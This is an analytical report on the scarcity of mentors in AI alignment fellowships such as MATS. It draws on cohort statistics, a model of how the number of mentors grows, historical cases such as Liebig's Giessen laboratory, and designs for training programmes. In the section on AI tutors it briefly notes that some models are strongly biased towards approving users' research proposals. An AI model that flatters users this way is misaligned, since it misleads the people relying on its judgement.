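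The two studies may disagree about citations because they measured group size differently. The Academic Family Tree counts postdocs and research assistants as trainees along with doctoral students, so some of its big groups may have contained many experienced people. Broström counted postdocs separately from students and found that citations fell with each additional student but rose by about 3.7% with each additional postdoc, although the evidence for the postdoc result is weaker. On these estimates, two more postdocs would offset three more students.

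The two studies also measure different outcomes. Xing, Ma and colleagues looked at who reached the very top over a whole career, while Broström's method is more sensitive to how a typical graduate did in the first few years. A group that produces two stars and neglects everyone else would do well in the first study and badly in the second. The Swedish graduates also finished more than ten years after the last people in the citation ranking, and the big groups' advantage had already halved by then. It is quite possible that both results are right, and separating students from postdocs in the Family Tree data would be a good way to check.

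Neither study gives a maximum number of trainees. If each extra student really did reduce every group member's citations by 2.5%, the total citations for a group of *N* students would be proportional to *N* × *e*^(−0.025*N*). That total keeps rising until *N* reaches 40, though few groups in the data were anywhere near that large. A sixth student would slightly harm the other five but raise the group's total by about 17%. That is a reason to take the sixth student only if they would otherwise get no training. If an equally good mentor has just two students, the sixth student should go to that mentor. The calculation ignores the mentor's own research.

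A small group does not guarantee a mentor's attention either. preLights, a site that summarises new biology research, describes a survey of graduate students in which those in very small laboratories, like those in large ones, tended to meet with mentors less often.

### Are alignment mentors scarce?

Far more people want to mentor at MATS than it can use, even though hiring managers blame the shortage of junior jobs on a shortage of supervisors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and expected to take 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned for 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

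The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen steadily.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The figures for 2022 come from MATS. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, is the source for the following cohort, and elsewhere gives 23 mentors, or 2.7 fellows each. The ratios are only a rough guide to workload, because several mentors now often share a project. They also don't show how unevenly MATS distributes fellows. In winter 2024–25 the average mentor had two fellows, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. These differ because a mentor with five fellows counts once among the mentors and five times among the fellows.

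So MATS has plenty of willing mentors, at least for technical work. Governance mentors were harder to find in 2024. MATS wrote to 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security, asked them to pass the message on, and heard from seven who were interested. In reply to a reader of the retrospective, it said that available mentors were "clearly a limiting constraint" on a larger move into governance. Even on the technical side, having enough people apply to mentor doesn't guarantee that every place is filled. Some of the mentors chosen for winter 2024–25 took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and after turning to its waiting list it still filled only 77 of the 80 places.

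Excellent mentors are harder to find than willing ones. MATS asked 12 advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers to rate mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and the median applicant received four ratings. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, then added some rated between 5 and 7, mainly to cover a wider range of research. It accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability and 11 of 18 in oversight and control.

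MATS had room for mentors rated 5 or 6, which suggests that it wasn't turning away large numbers rated 7 or above and that most of the surplus applicants had lower ratings. But MATS set its cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so a rejected applicant was not necessarily a poor mentor. The advisers were judging research directions as well as people, and a good teacher with an unfashionable agenda could easily have scored 5.

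Funding has sometimes limited the number of trainees more than mentor capacity has. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford to admit as many fellows as its chosen mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour allowed it to admit about 18 more, more than a quarter of the cohort. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel. At those rates, the 143 additional fellows that mentors asked for in winter 2024–25 would have cost about $6 million in stipends and computing alone.

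Yet the same retrospective quotes MATS's belief that mentor time is its "limiting constraint". This makes more sense as a claim about the value of that time than about how much of it mentors will offer. Of the mentors surveyed that winter, 95% said another fellow would have taken time from their own projects, while 20% said one would have taken time from their other fellows. Most could therefore have taken another fellow without neglecting the ones they had, but the field would have lost some of their research.

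The hiring managers may still be right. A MATS mentor supervises for about three months, and the programme finds the fellows, pays them and helps to manage them. An organisation that hires a junior has to pay a salary and supervise that person for years. Someone may gladly mentor a MATS fellow and still have no time to supervise a junior hire.

### What stable ratings can hide

Mentors' ratings of fellows have not declined as MATS has grown, though one might expect fellows to do worse if good mentors were running out. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average scores of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive cohorts. The share of fellows who scored 8 or more was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%.

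According to the analysis, keeping the same distribution of ratings while growing is a kind of improvement. That would be true if a 7 meant the same thing each time, but the mentors and the ways of measuring changed from cohort to cohort. A mentor who has supervised 30 fellows may give a 7 to someone who would get a 9 from a first-time mentor. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if the whole cohort was better or worse than the last. And if MATS added mentors who care mostly about machine-learning skill, ratings could hold steady while fellows' understanding of AI risk declined, especially since MATS found that each mentor's ratings mostly reflect one overall impression.

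Better applicants could also have hidden worse mentoring. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that applications rose from 878 in the second of these cohorts to 2,210 in summer 2026. A programme that picks from a larger pool should get stronger fellows, so a flat average might even mean they were learning less. The number of fellows per mentor was also falling over these years, so the ratings give almost no evidence of what would happen if each mentor took more.

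In a fairer test, the same panel would score fellows' final reports from several cohorts together, with names and dates removed. The scores would still reflect both the fellows and their mentors, but they would all be on one scale.

### Research managers

Research managers are the most developed attempt to save mentors' time. MATS tried this in autumn 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. Every week, a staff member met each of Perez's fellows, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and then wrote him a report. Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins.

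MATS extended the scheme to most fellows the following winter and surveyed them at the end. The median mentor estimated that the scheme had given them four more productive hours over ten weeks, and the average estimate was 8.9. For fellows, the median was ten hours and the average 21.

These savings are small compared with the time it takes to supervise another person. Fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, or 30 hours over the programme. The mentors who answered saved about 130 hours in total. If they had spent all of that time on new fellows, they could have added about four to the cohort of 63.

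Fellows gained about 1,200 hours altogether, so research managers seem to add supervision more than they replace it. When MATS asked mentors whether they would otherwise have spent this extra time with their fellows, 57% said "probably not". The scheme can even increase a mentor's workload. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after learning from a research manager that the fellows wanted them.

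All these figures are people's own estimates of what would have happened without a research manager, and nobody ran a comparison group. The explanation for the benefit is plausible, though. Fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will help decide whether they get an extension, and a research manager can hear about those problems sooner. An article in Nature (2025) about doctoral supervision similarly argues that short, regular check-ins save time later by catching small problems early. Someone without research experience can catch only some problems, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that theirs could have had more research experience.

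### Older trainees as teachers

Broström's result for postdocs is some evidence that people between the student and the professor in seniority can do part of the mentor's job. They are close enough to the work to notice a mistake the same day and have usually finished a project of their own. One MATS fellow whose mentor was not very involved still felt sufficiently supported, thanks to another fellow, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort.

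*Ten simple rules for an inclusive summer coding program for non-computer-science undergraduates* describes teams of four or five students working under someone a year or two ahead of them. A faculty adviser devises a project the team is likely to complete, and the older student handles most of the daily questions. The organisers chose the team size largely from experience. Smaller teams sometimes fell apart, and in larger ones it was hard to give everybody a distinct part of the project.

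Undergraduates learning to program mostly need answers that someone a year ahead already has. Fellows soon reach questions that nobody has answered, and an older trainee may be little better at those than a newer one. An older trainee can also pass on a bad habit to four people at once. A programme could limit the damage by having the mentor review one decision from each project every week, including some the older trainee thought were easy.

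Some groups manage without senior people present. *Development of a peer and near-peer mentoring program to support early career research faculty* describes weekly meetings where new faculty members from different departments gave one another accountability and a sense of belonging. Because they worked in different fields, they probably couldn't judge each other's research in detail. Such a group might spare a mentor some conversations about workload or a difficult colleague, but not many about experiments.

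Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, has candidates train with peers before the fellowship begins. In winter 2023–24 he accepted 30 people for a month of remote training in interpretability. They watched him do research live, attended lectures, discussed papers and programmed in pairs, then spent two weeks on a research sprint with a partner. He took ten of them into the main programme, mostly based on their work in the sprint. He therefore individually supervises only people whose work he has already seen. The other 20 spent a month training without getting a place, although one trainee who was not selected the previous winter said the training had helped them decide whether to pursue interpretability.

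### AI tools as tutors

AI models could answer many of the questions that fellows now take to an older trainee, such as why a training run has crashed or what a term in a paper means. Fellows can ask a model at any hour, and they needn't feel embarrassed about repeating a question. If a mentor spends 20 minutes of each weekly hour on questions like these, a good AI tutor could free a third of the meeting.

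How much of a mentor's time coding agents free is still a guess. Employers told MATS Research that juniors often accept whatever code an agent writes. If a fellow does this, the mentor may save 20 minutes on explanations but lose an hour finding a mistake that the fellow would have noticed when writing the code by hand.

Models are less reliable for deciding which project to do, and some are strongly biased towards approving proposals. A fellow who asks such a model whether an idea is good will get a yes too often, and may come to the next meeting more confident without being better prepared.

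MATS could fairly easily measure how an AI tutor affects mentors' time. It could give half its streams, chosen at random, a tutor with access to the stream's past projects and common mistakes, and ask mentors in every stream to log their hours and what they spent them on. Someone outside the streams should also check the fellows' results, because a tutor that saves mentors time by letting errors through would otherwise look like a success.

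## Do trainees become the next mentors?

A mentor who takes more trainees helps more people this year, but the size of the field over ten years depends on how many of those trainees become mentors, how soon they start, and how long they continue. A small model shows how these factors combine.

### A model of growth

Suppose each mentor takes on *k* trainees a year. A share *p* of them become mentors *L* years after starting, and a share *d* of existing mentors stop each year. If these values stay the same, the number of mentors settles into growth at a steady yearly rate *g*, where

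*g* + *d* = *pk*(1 + *g*)^(1−*L*)

The left side is the number of new mentors the field needs each year, per existing mentor, to grow while replacing those who stop. The right side is the number that training supplies. It includes a power of (1 + *g*) because next year's new mentors began training when the field was smaller and had fewer places.

If *k* = 3, *p* = 0.1, *L* = 3 and *d* = 0.1, the equation gives growth of about 13% a year. These values are only illustrative, although the MATS cohort that Rocket and colleagues described had about three fellows per mentor. At that growth rate, a field with 100 mentors now had about 78 two years ago. Those 78 took on about 233 trainees, of whom 23 will become mentors next year, three years after they started. Ten of the current 100 mentors will stop mentoring, so the field will have 113 next year.

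| Change to the starting values | Yearly growth | Mentors after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 350 |
| Six trainees per mentor instead of three | 27% | 1,100 |
| Six trainees per mentor, but 5% become mentors instead of 10% | 13% | 350 |
| One year to become a mentor instead of three | 20% | 620 |
| Five years to become a mentor | 10% | 270 |
| 20% of mentors stop each year instead of 10% | 6% | 190 |

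If doubling the number of trainees halves each one's chance of becoming a mentor, current mentors would supervise twice as many people and the field would end up with no more mentors than before. A fall that large is plausible, since physicists from big research groups stayed in academia at about half the rate of those from small ones.

The field stops growing when *pk* equals *d*. With three trainees per mentor, that happens when one trainee in 30 becomes a mentor. Recruits from other fields can make up some of the shortfall in mentors. If five experienced outsiders joined each year for every 100 existing mentors, growth would rise from 13% to about 17%.

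The least realistic assumption is that *p* stays the same as the field grows. Trainees can become mentors only if somebody employs them, and the number of jobs may not keep up. The model also treats everyone who never mentors as adding nothing, though most of them presumably do useful work. The model is still useful for looking at earlier cases where a few teachers reached many students.

### Liebig's laboratory at Giessen

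The German chemist Justus Liebig learned research as an apprentice. In the winter of 1823–24 he worked in Paris with Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who could take only an occasional student. According to Morell's *The Chemist Breeders*, Liebig learned exact methods of analysis there, along with "the less tangible arts of scientific research". He also decided to open a laboratory in Germany that would always have room for students. In 1824, aged 21, he became a professor at the small University of Giessen.

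Gay-Lussac's way of teaching did not work for large groups. Liebig, quoted in Merz (1906), recalled that practical teaching became his greatest difficulty as student numbers grew, because teaching many people at once required an ordered plan. Büttner describes the plan in *Gießener Schüler Justus von Liebigs mit späteren Tätigkeiten in der Medizin*. Beginners took a basic course known as the "alphabet". Liebig then gave assistants and able students, most of them working towards doctorates, separate parts of a larger research project. Every morning each of them reported what he had done and what he meant to do next, and Liebig agreed or objected. Beyond that he gave no real instruction, and students had to work out how to proceed themselves. They published the results under their own names, usually in the journal Liebig edited.

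The plan relied on a piece of glassware for measuring the carbon in organic compounds. To make this measurement, a chemist burns a sample and measures the carbon dioxide it gives off, which only a few of the best chemists could do accurately before 1830. Liebig passed the gas through five connected bulbs of potassium hydroxide solution, which absorbed it, so that he could simply weigh it. He boasted to a friend that his laboratory had completed 72 analyses in three months without a failure, while the great Swedish chemist Berzelius had needed 18 months for 21, about one-twentieth the rate. Morell thinks it mattered even more that any determined student could learn the method, so people who were not brilliant could do competent research. By 1846, fifteen students were able to publish 32 papers in a single year.

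Büttner takes his numbers from a study by Joseph Fruton. Between 1830 and 1850, more than 700 people studied chemistry or pharmacy at Giessen, more than 300 of them took part in the group's research, and 46 of Liebig's students became professors at universities or medical schools. So Liebig took on about 15 new research trainees a year, five times as many as the mentor in the model. About 7% of all the students became professors, or at most about 15% of the researchers, which is close to the model's 10%. Liebig had assistants, and a professor doesn't necessarily train researchers, but he seems to have raised *k* a great deal without a steep fall in *p*.

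Liebig also worked to find his students jobs. Morell reports that most of the better ones became teachers, often in posts Liebig had found for them. In 1845 he suggested three former assistants for the chair at a new College of Chemistry in London. August Wilhelm Hofmann got it, with Liebig accepting the terms on his behalf, and ran the college much as Liebig ran his laboratory at Giessen. Britain already had many of Liebig's former students, since ChemistryViews counts 83 who came from there. The Science History Institute says that laboratories elsewhere in Europe, and later in the United States, widely imitated Liebig's model.

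Growth like this could not have continued for long. If each of the 46 professors had trained 46 more, there would have been over 2,000, far more than universities could have employed.

Morell compares Giessen with the laboratory of Thomas Thomson, who had begun teaching practical chemistry at Glasgow a few years earlier. Thomson also set students to work on a shared programme, but he had no simple, reliable method for them to use, and in 1827 Berzelius publicly attacked the accuracy of his results. Thomson published most of his students' analyses in his own books, as sole author. At least six of his pupils went on to Giessen for further training. His research school had been declining for years by the time he gave up his chair, which went to a pupil of Liebig's.

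Thomson had other disadvantages. He lectured to as many as 222 first-year students, and one spring he spent about 130 hours examining medical candidates. Many other chemists were already working on minerals, his main subject, whereas organic chemistry was largely unexplored. He also complained that Glasgow's factories took his most promising pupils. So the comparison can't show that the method alone made the difference. *Origins and Spread of the ‘Giessen Model’ in University Science* (2023) also rejects the old explanation that one great man was responsible. Besides the apparatus, it credits two developments in organic chemistry, the discovery of isomers (different compounds made of the same atoms) and the new practice of working out problems with formulas on paper. It also describes sociologists' 1960 argument that Germany's many separate universities offered the careers that drew people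 into science. In the model, those careers would be a reason for a high *p* that had little to do with Liebig's teaching.

Munday (1995), in *Sturm und Dung*, thinks historians have paid too much attention to the research school. He estimates that only about a fifth of Liebig's students worked on problems in organic chemistry that Liebig had suggested and directed. Many others went into industry and government, where they did as much to spread his ideas. The same was true in Glasgow, where Liebig credited Thomson and a colleague with the city's chemical industry. A programme that counted only future mentors as successes would leave out most of these people.

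Giessen's success had drawbacks too. Hofmann remembered that he and his fellow students were ready "to make any attack at his bidding", which sounds more like loyalty than independence. Students also spent their time on questions that chemical analysis could answer. And the work wore Liebig out. JCE Software's *Justus Liebig (1803-1873)* attributes his decision to give up laboratory teaching in 1852 to the strain of his early career.

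Alignment research has few methods as dependable as Liebig's. Where such methods exist, an AI agent may now be able to do the routine work that once let an ordinary student publish, so Giessen is a less encouraging precedent than it would have been ten years ago.

### A summer course on viruses

Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, wanted more people to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. So in 1945 he started a summer course on them at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island. Each session lasted about three weeks. Other people soon took over the teaching, and the course continued for about 25 years.

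Phages suited a short course because experiments on them are cheap and fast. A student spreads bacteria and viruses on a plate and can count the clear spots where the viruses have killed the bacteria by the next day. Delbrück had also persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages, so newcomers could compare their results with everyone else's from the start.

Some students were already accomplished scientists in other fields. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947, and Benzer, also trained as a physicist, took it in 1948 and later used phages to map the inside of a gene. Such people needed a problem, a method and an introduction to the people working on it from the three-week course, because they already knew how to do research. In the model's terms, the course mainly brought in outsiders and shortened *L*. It is therefore a better precedent for retraining experienced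 researchers than for teaching beginners.

A course that teaches everyone the same material can also lead them all to miss the same things. The agreement on seven phages, for example, narrowed what the group noticed. All seven kill the cells they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück doubted this for years, and the decisive work came from André Lwoff's laboratory in Paris.

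It is hard to say how much of molecular biology's growth the course caused. Many of the best-known accounts come from people who stayed in the field, including the contributors to *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a book of recollections published in 1966 for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. People who took the course and returned to other work had less reason to write about it.

### Crowded physics classes

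American physics grew unusually fast after 1945, when the government was paying for research and wanted more physicists. Historian David Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) describes how this growth changed the teaching of quantum mechanics. Before the war, teachers had often spent time on what the theory meant, including whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. As classrooms became crowded, teachers and textbooks concentrated on calculation, which is easier to teach to a large group and much easier to mark.

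Kaiser found that teachers with smaller classes kept more of the philosophical discussion, which makes class size a more convincing explanation for its decline, although other things also changed in those years and physicists might have lost interest in philosophy anyway. The country gained many physicists who could calculate well, but their training gave them less practice in arguing about questions with no standard method of solution, such as which research problem to choose. Kaiser's evidence concerns what students were taught, so it cannot show whether they did worse research as a result.

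Around 1970 the government cut its spending, and new physicists suddenly far outnumbered the jobs available. Universities had admitted those students years earlier, when prospects were good. Such a mismatch is the main danger in expanding training quickly, because a programme can choose *k* today, but *p* depends on how many jobs there are when the trainees finish.

### Where alignment fellows go

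MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. It repeated both figures, still for pre-2025 alumni, when it advertised its autumn 2026 programme. The figures therefore leave out later cohorts, which make up a large part of all alumni.

MATS's 2024 survey covered alumni of its first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research.

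The 54% of alumni who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. Out of every 100 alumni, 46 replied and about 36 of them worked on alignment (0.46 × 0.78 = 0.36). The true share would be 36% if none of the other 54 worked on alignment, 63% if half did, and 90% if all did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who have left the field are probably less interested in answering a survey about it.

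"Working on alignment" also covers very different situations. One respondent was about to join a team at Anthropic. Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. An independent researcher who depends on a grant that ends in six months is not in a good position to take on trainees, even if their work is excellent.

The 123 people who answered MATS's 2025 survey were probably its more engaged alumni. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so if it wrote to all of them, only about 27% replied. In the survey's summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but in the table the range is 83% to 100%, with an average of 95% weighted by cohort size. The table also implies that 81% work at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters of respondents must be in both categories. MATS may have counted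 safety teams at AI companies in both, but a coding error seems at least as likely. The survey is not much use for estimating retention until somebody explains the difference between the summary and the table.

The data are clearer for a smaller group, the 36 fellows who continued into MATS's spring 2024 extension. The percentages MATS reports correspond to whole numbers of people out of 36, so it seems to have tracked all of them. MATS found that within five months of finishing, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety work. In December 2024, 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing doctorates, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. These fellows had already won a place on the extension, so one would expect them to do better than the average MATS fellow. But five months is a short time to find a job, and some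 of the six people without one may have found one soon afterwards.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety, and that many more took safety jobs elsewhere. Anthropic knows whom it hired, so the 35% figure does not depend on who answers a survey. It is best read as a minimum for the share who stayed in the field at first, since it excludes those who went elsewhere. The programme has also grown quickly. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that it started in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people and that more than 200 have now taken part. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, compared with over 65% of all fellows so far. Some of that drop may be because recent fellows have not had time to publish.

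ERA has published accounts of its former fellows' careers but not the share who stayed. It says its 2023 account is not meant as proof of the programme's impact, and ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features selected people. One of them went on to lead work on an international report on AI safety and is now at Microsoft. Such examples show applicants what is possible, but not how common these careers are.

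The broadest count comes from outside the programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI, and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without formally defining safety work. The profiles included some current fellows, who are in the field by definition. They left out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which may be more common among people who have changed careers. The agreement with MATS's 80% is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* considers a true figure well above 80% unlikely and gives several reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

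Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable because it needed less judgement. About 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The figure was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. Clay thought this inefficient. A reader replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three, which seems fair. But a second fellowship uses another mentor's time and delays the point at which the person could become a mentor, so a programme that counts these people as successes should take both effects into account.

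### How many fellows now mentor

None of these figures is an estimate of *p*, because someone can work in alignment for years without supervising anyone. A field could keep 80% of its trainees and still have too few mentors.

Some alumni do mentor. Alex Cloud did so within a year of being a fellow, and MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn as both an alumnus and a mentor. One respondent to the 2024 survey was spending nearly all their time on research, building a team and mentoring. Many of the 10% who founded start-ups presumably supervise staff too, but 10% may be a poor estimate of *p*, because founders don't necessarily train newcomers and alumni who never founded anything may do so. No programme here reports what share of its alumni have become mentors.

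The share of trainees who must become mentors to keep the number of mentors steady depends on how many trainees each mentor takes. In summer 2026 MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor. If that were a mentor's total for the year and 10% of mentors stopped annually, about 8% of fellows would have to become mentors to replace them. The share is smaller when mentors take part in several cohorts, because they train more people, and MATS can also recruit mentors who were never fellows, so it is not in danger of running out. But the programme has been growing partly by bringing in mentors it did not train, and its own alumni might not have been enough for that growth.

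The programmes also don't report how soon alumni start to mentor. Cloud's example shows that it can happen quickly. In the model, growth would rise from 13% to 20% if trainees became mentors after one year instead of three. Trainees who start sooner might be worse mentors, though. In the 2024 survey, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. If early promotion reduced the share of the next generation who became mentors from 10% to just under 8%, the gain in growth would disappear.

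What alumni would have done without the programme is the hardest thing to find out. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% thought that without the programme they would "possibly" or "probably" never have published their work. That question covers only publication, and "possibly" is a weak answer. Founders have given more informative answers. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo Research's existence. Another founder thought that something like the research agenda of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation, would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. A few respondents thought the programme had set them back, including one who came away feeling out of place in the field and became less involved.

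Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has argued that the realistic alternative for many fellows is to get a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some would succeed. Suppose ten out of 100 fellows become mentors and six of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then added only four mentors to the field. The growth model can describe how fast the field is growing, but not how much each programme contributed. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis would be better than one by MATS.

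MATS could partly answer this by checking how many of its past fellows appear on its later lists of mentors. That count would miss alumni who supervise people at companies, universities or other fellowships, so a short follow-up survey should ask all alumni when they first supervised a trainee. MATS would also have to compare cohorts at the same number of years after the fellowship.

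## Designing a programme when mentors are scarce

The number of future mentors a programme produces depends partly on how it uses its current mentors. If 20 mentors each give four hours a week for twelve weeks, the programme has 80 hours a week to divide among its trainees.

A programme with 80 mentor hours a week can train 40 people in an individual design, where each trainee spends two hours a week alone with a mentor. In a group design, two mentors meet a group of five trainees, who have separate projects, for two hours a week. Each group uses four mentor hours, so the programme can run 20 groups and train 100 people. A staged design puts 60 new trainees in 12 such groups, which takes 48 hours, and uses the other 32 to give two individual hours each to 16 people chosen from earlier groups.

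| | Individual | Group | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trainees per round | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| People in the programme at once | 40 | 100 | 76 |
| Weekly meeting time on a trainee's own project | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes, then 120 for those chosen |
| Mentor hours per trainee | 24 | 9.6 | 9.6, or 33.6 for those chosen |
| Stipends and computing per round | $1.7 million | $4.3 million | $3.3 million |

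The costs are based on the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers each fellow for summer 2027. A programme short of both money and mentors may not be able to afford 100 trainees.

The group design's large lead in numbers depends on the individual design giving each trainee two hours a week. At one hour a week, the minimum on MATS's *Winter 2026* page, the individual design would train 80 people. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda describes another way to save time, in which two fellows write one paper together and share a 90-minute weekly meeting with him. On that schedule, 80 hours would cover 53 pairs, or 106 people, and each project would get 90 minutes of attention instead of 24. But each pair shares one set of research decisions, so each fellow gets less practice making them.

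### What to expect from each design

Completion rates should hardly differ between the designs, because few people drop out of a twelve-week programme. I expect this even if collective supervision helped doctoral students in Stockholm finish.

There is some evidence that trainees learn research skills in group discussions if more experienced people take part. Feldon, Litson and colleagues, in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, followed 336 biology students at 53 American universities for four years. Each year the students submitted a piece of research writing they had done alone, and two raters scored it on twelve skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis and considering other explanations for a result. The odds that a student would improve steadily were 4.2 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 11.1) where postdocs joined in laboratory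 discussions. The mere presence of postdocs in the laboratory made no clear difference, and neither did anything the students reported about their advisers' mentoring.

Feldon and colleagues overstate this result when they say students were over four times as likely to improve. If 20% of students improved steadily without such postdocs, an odds ratio of 4.2 would raise the share to about 51%, or two and a half times as many. They also tested many combinations of people and activities, some of which would look important by chance, and good laboratories may attract both talkative postdocs and promising students. The result is still a reason to mix experienced trainees with new ones. In the staged design, the 16 continuing trainees can attend group meetings for this purpose, although they will know much less than a postdoc.

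In the individual design, a mentor has time to teach research taste by going through a trainee's ideas one by one and explaining each judgement. In the group design, the trainee hears two mentors judge five projects a week and sometimes disagree. Nobody has compared the two designs. Groups are probably good enough for learning to design experiments, while individual meetings matter more once a trainee has to choose a problem. *Cohort based supervision*, from the Scottish Graduate School of Social Science (SGSSS), similarly advises supervisors that group supervision often works best early in a doctorate and that individual supervision becomes more important later. This is practical guidance that doesn't rest on a comparison with the reverse order.

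Nobody knows which design would produce the most independent researchers. A trainee who has two hours a week with a mentor can easily just carry out the mentor's ideas. With only 24 minutes a week, the trainee has to make more decisions alone, which could teach independence or waste a month. The staged design at least makes independence easier to see, because the programme can require everyone in the second stage to choose their own project.

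No programme publishes the share of its trainees who go on to mentor, so estimates of how each design affects the supply of mentors rest mostly on assumed rates. If 10% of the 40 individually trained people became mentors, each round would produce four. The group design would match that if 4% of its 100 trainees became mentors. The staged design would match it if 4% of the 44 people who leave after the group stage did so, along with 14% of the 16 who continue. Even if group training halved the 10% rate, which is conceivable given the physics survival rates, 100 trainees would still produce five mentors. But this assumes that the field has jobs for them all, and a programme running three rounds a year would send out 300 people.

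The staged design therefore looks like the best choice for most programmes, mainly because mentors see three months of someone's work before committing many hours to them. The evidence for this is weak, and the design's advantage depends on mentors choosing well.

### Choosing who continues

Nanda's MATS stream already works in stages, with remote training before the fellowship. The first stage now lasts five weeks and takes about 32 people. About eight of them, chosen largely on their sprint projects, continue to the research phase, a proportion close to the 16 out of 60 in the staged design. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a first stage of the same size and length for the following round.

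The programme also has to be worthwhile for those who don't continue. In one round, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. He says the median participant rates the first phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. He also warns that some people find the competition very stressful, and that participants have to organise their own learning because he is the only mentor for more than 30 people.

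The strongest objection to selecting people this early is that it favours those who already resemble the mentors. A newcomer from another field might be learning faster than anyone else and still be behind when the mentors choose. Because the people chosen get most of the individual attention and are the most likely to become mentors, each generation of mentors could pick people like themselves.

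Existing selection methods show signs of this. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* describes a "relevance multiplier" in the scoring for summer 2026. MATS kept an applicant's full research score if their experience directly matched the streams they applied to, but multiplied it by 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. An applicant with a score of 80 in a distant field would get 48, behind someone with 60 in the stream's own field. The overall MATS analysis also recommends telling reviewers which applicants have references from AI safety organisations, which would help people who already have contacts there.

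An early lead can also reflect opportunity more than ability. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2024), in *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group*, interviewed 40 students in their first two years. Undergraduate research had helped some of them narrow their interests and look for a group before they arrived, and those students had less trouble finding one.

However, the individual design also has to select people, and it relies on applications, which predict mentors' later ratings poorly. Choosing people after twelve weeks of work gives newcomers some time to catch up. In one of Nanda's cohorts, five of the eight people in the research phase had started with little experience in interpretability. That is a small group chosen by one mentor, but it shows that staged selection need not exclude newcomers.

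A programme could reduce the bias by having outsiders judge the work without seeing names, as MATS does for its extension. It could also fill ten of the 16 places on merit and draw the other six by lot from the next 12 candidates. If the six who won the draw did as well as the top ten over several rounds, the mentors' ranking would add little. The six who lost would form the kind of comparison group that alignment programmes lack.

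### When to match trainees with mentors

MATS matches most people to a stream before they start. For winter 2027, applicants to its empirical track take one or two standard tests before they rank streams. In summer 2026, 37% of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. Eighteen joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. Among the other 90, 44% joined their first choice and 73% joined one of their top three. Most people therefore got a stream they had ranked highly, but these figures don't measure whether the streams they preferred were the right ones for them.

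LASR Labs matches participants with projects later. They spend the first of 13 weeks assessing a handful of possible projects, then state their preferences and join teams of three or four, each with one supervisor and one paper to write. The week is meant to sort participants into teams and give them practice in deciding which research matters. LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but without a comparison group, this figure is little evidence of the effect of matching late.

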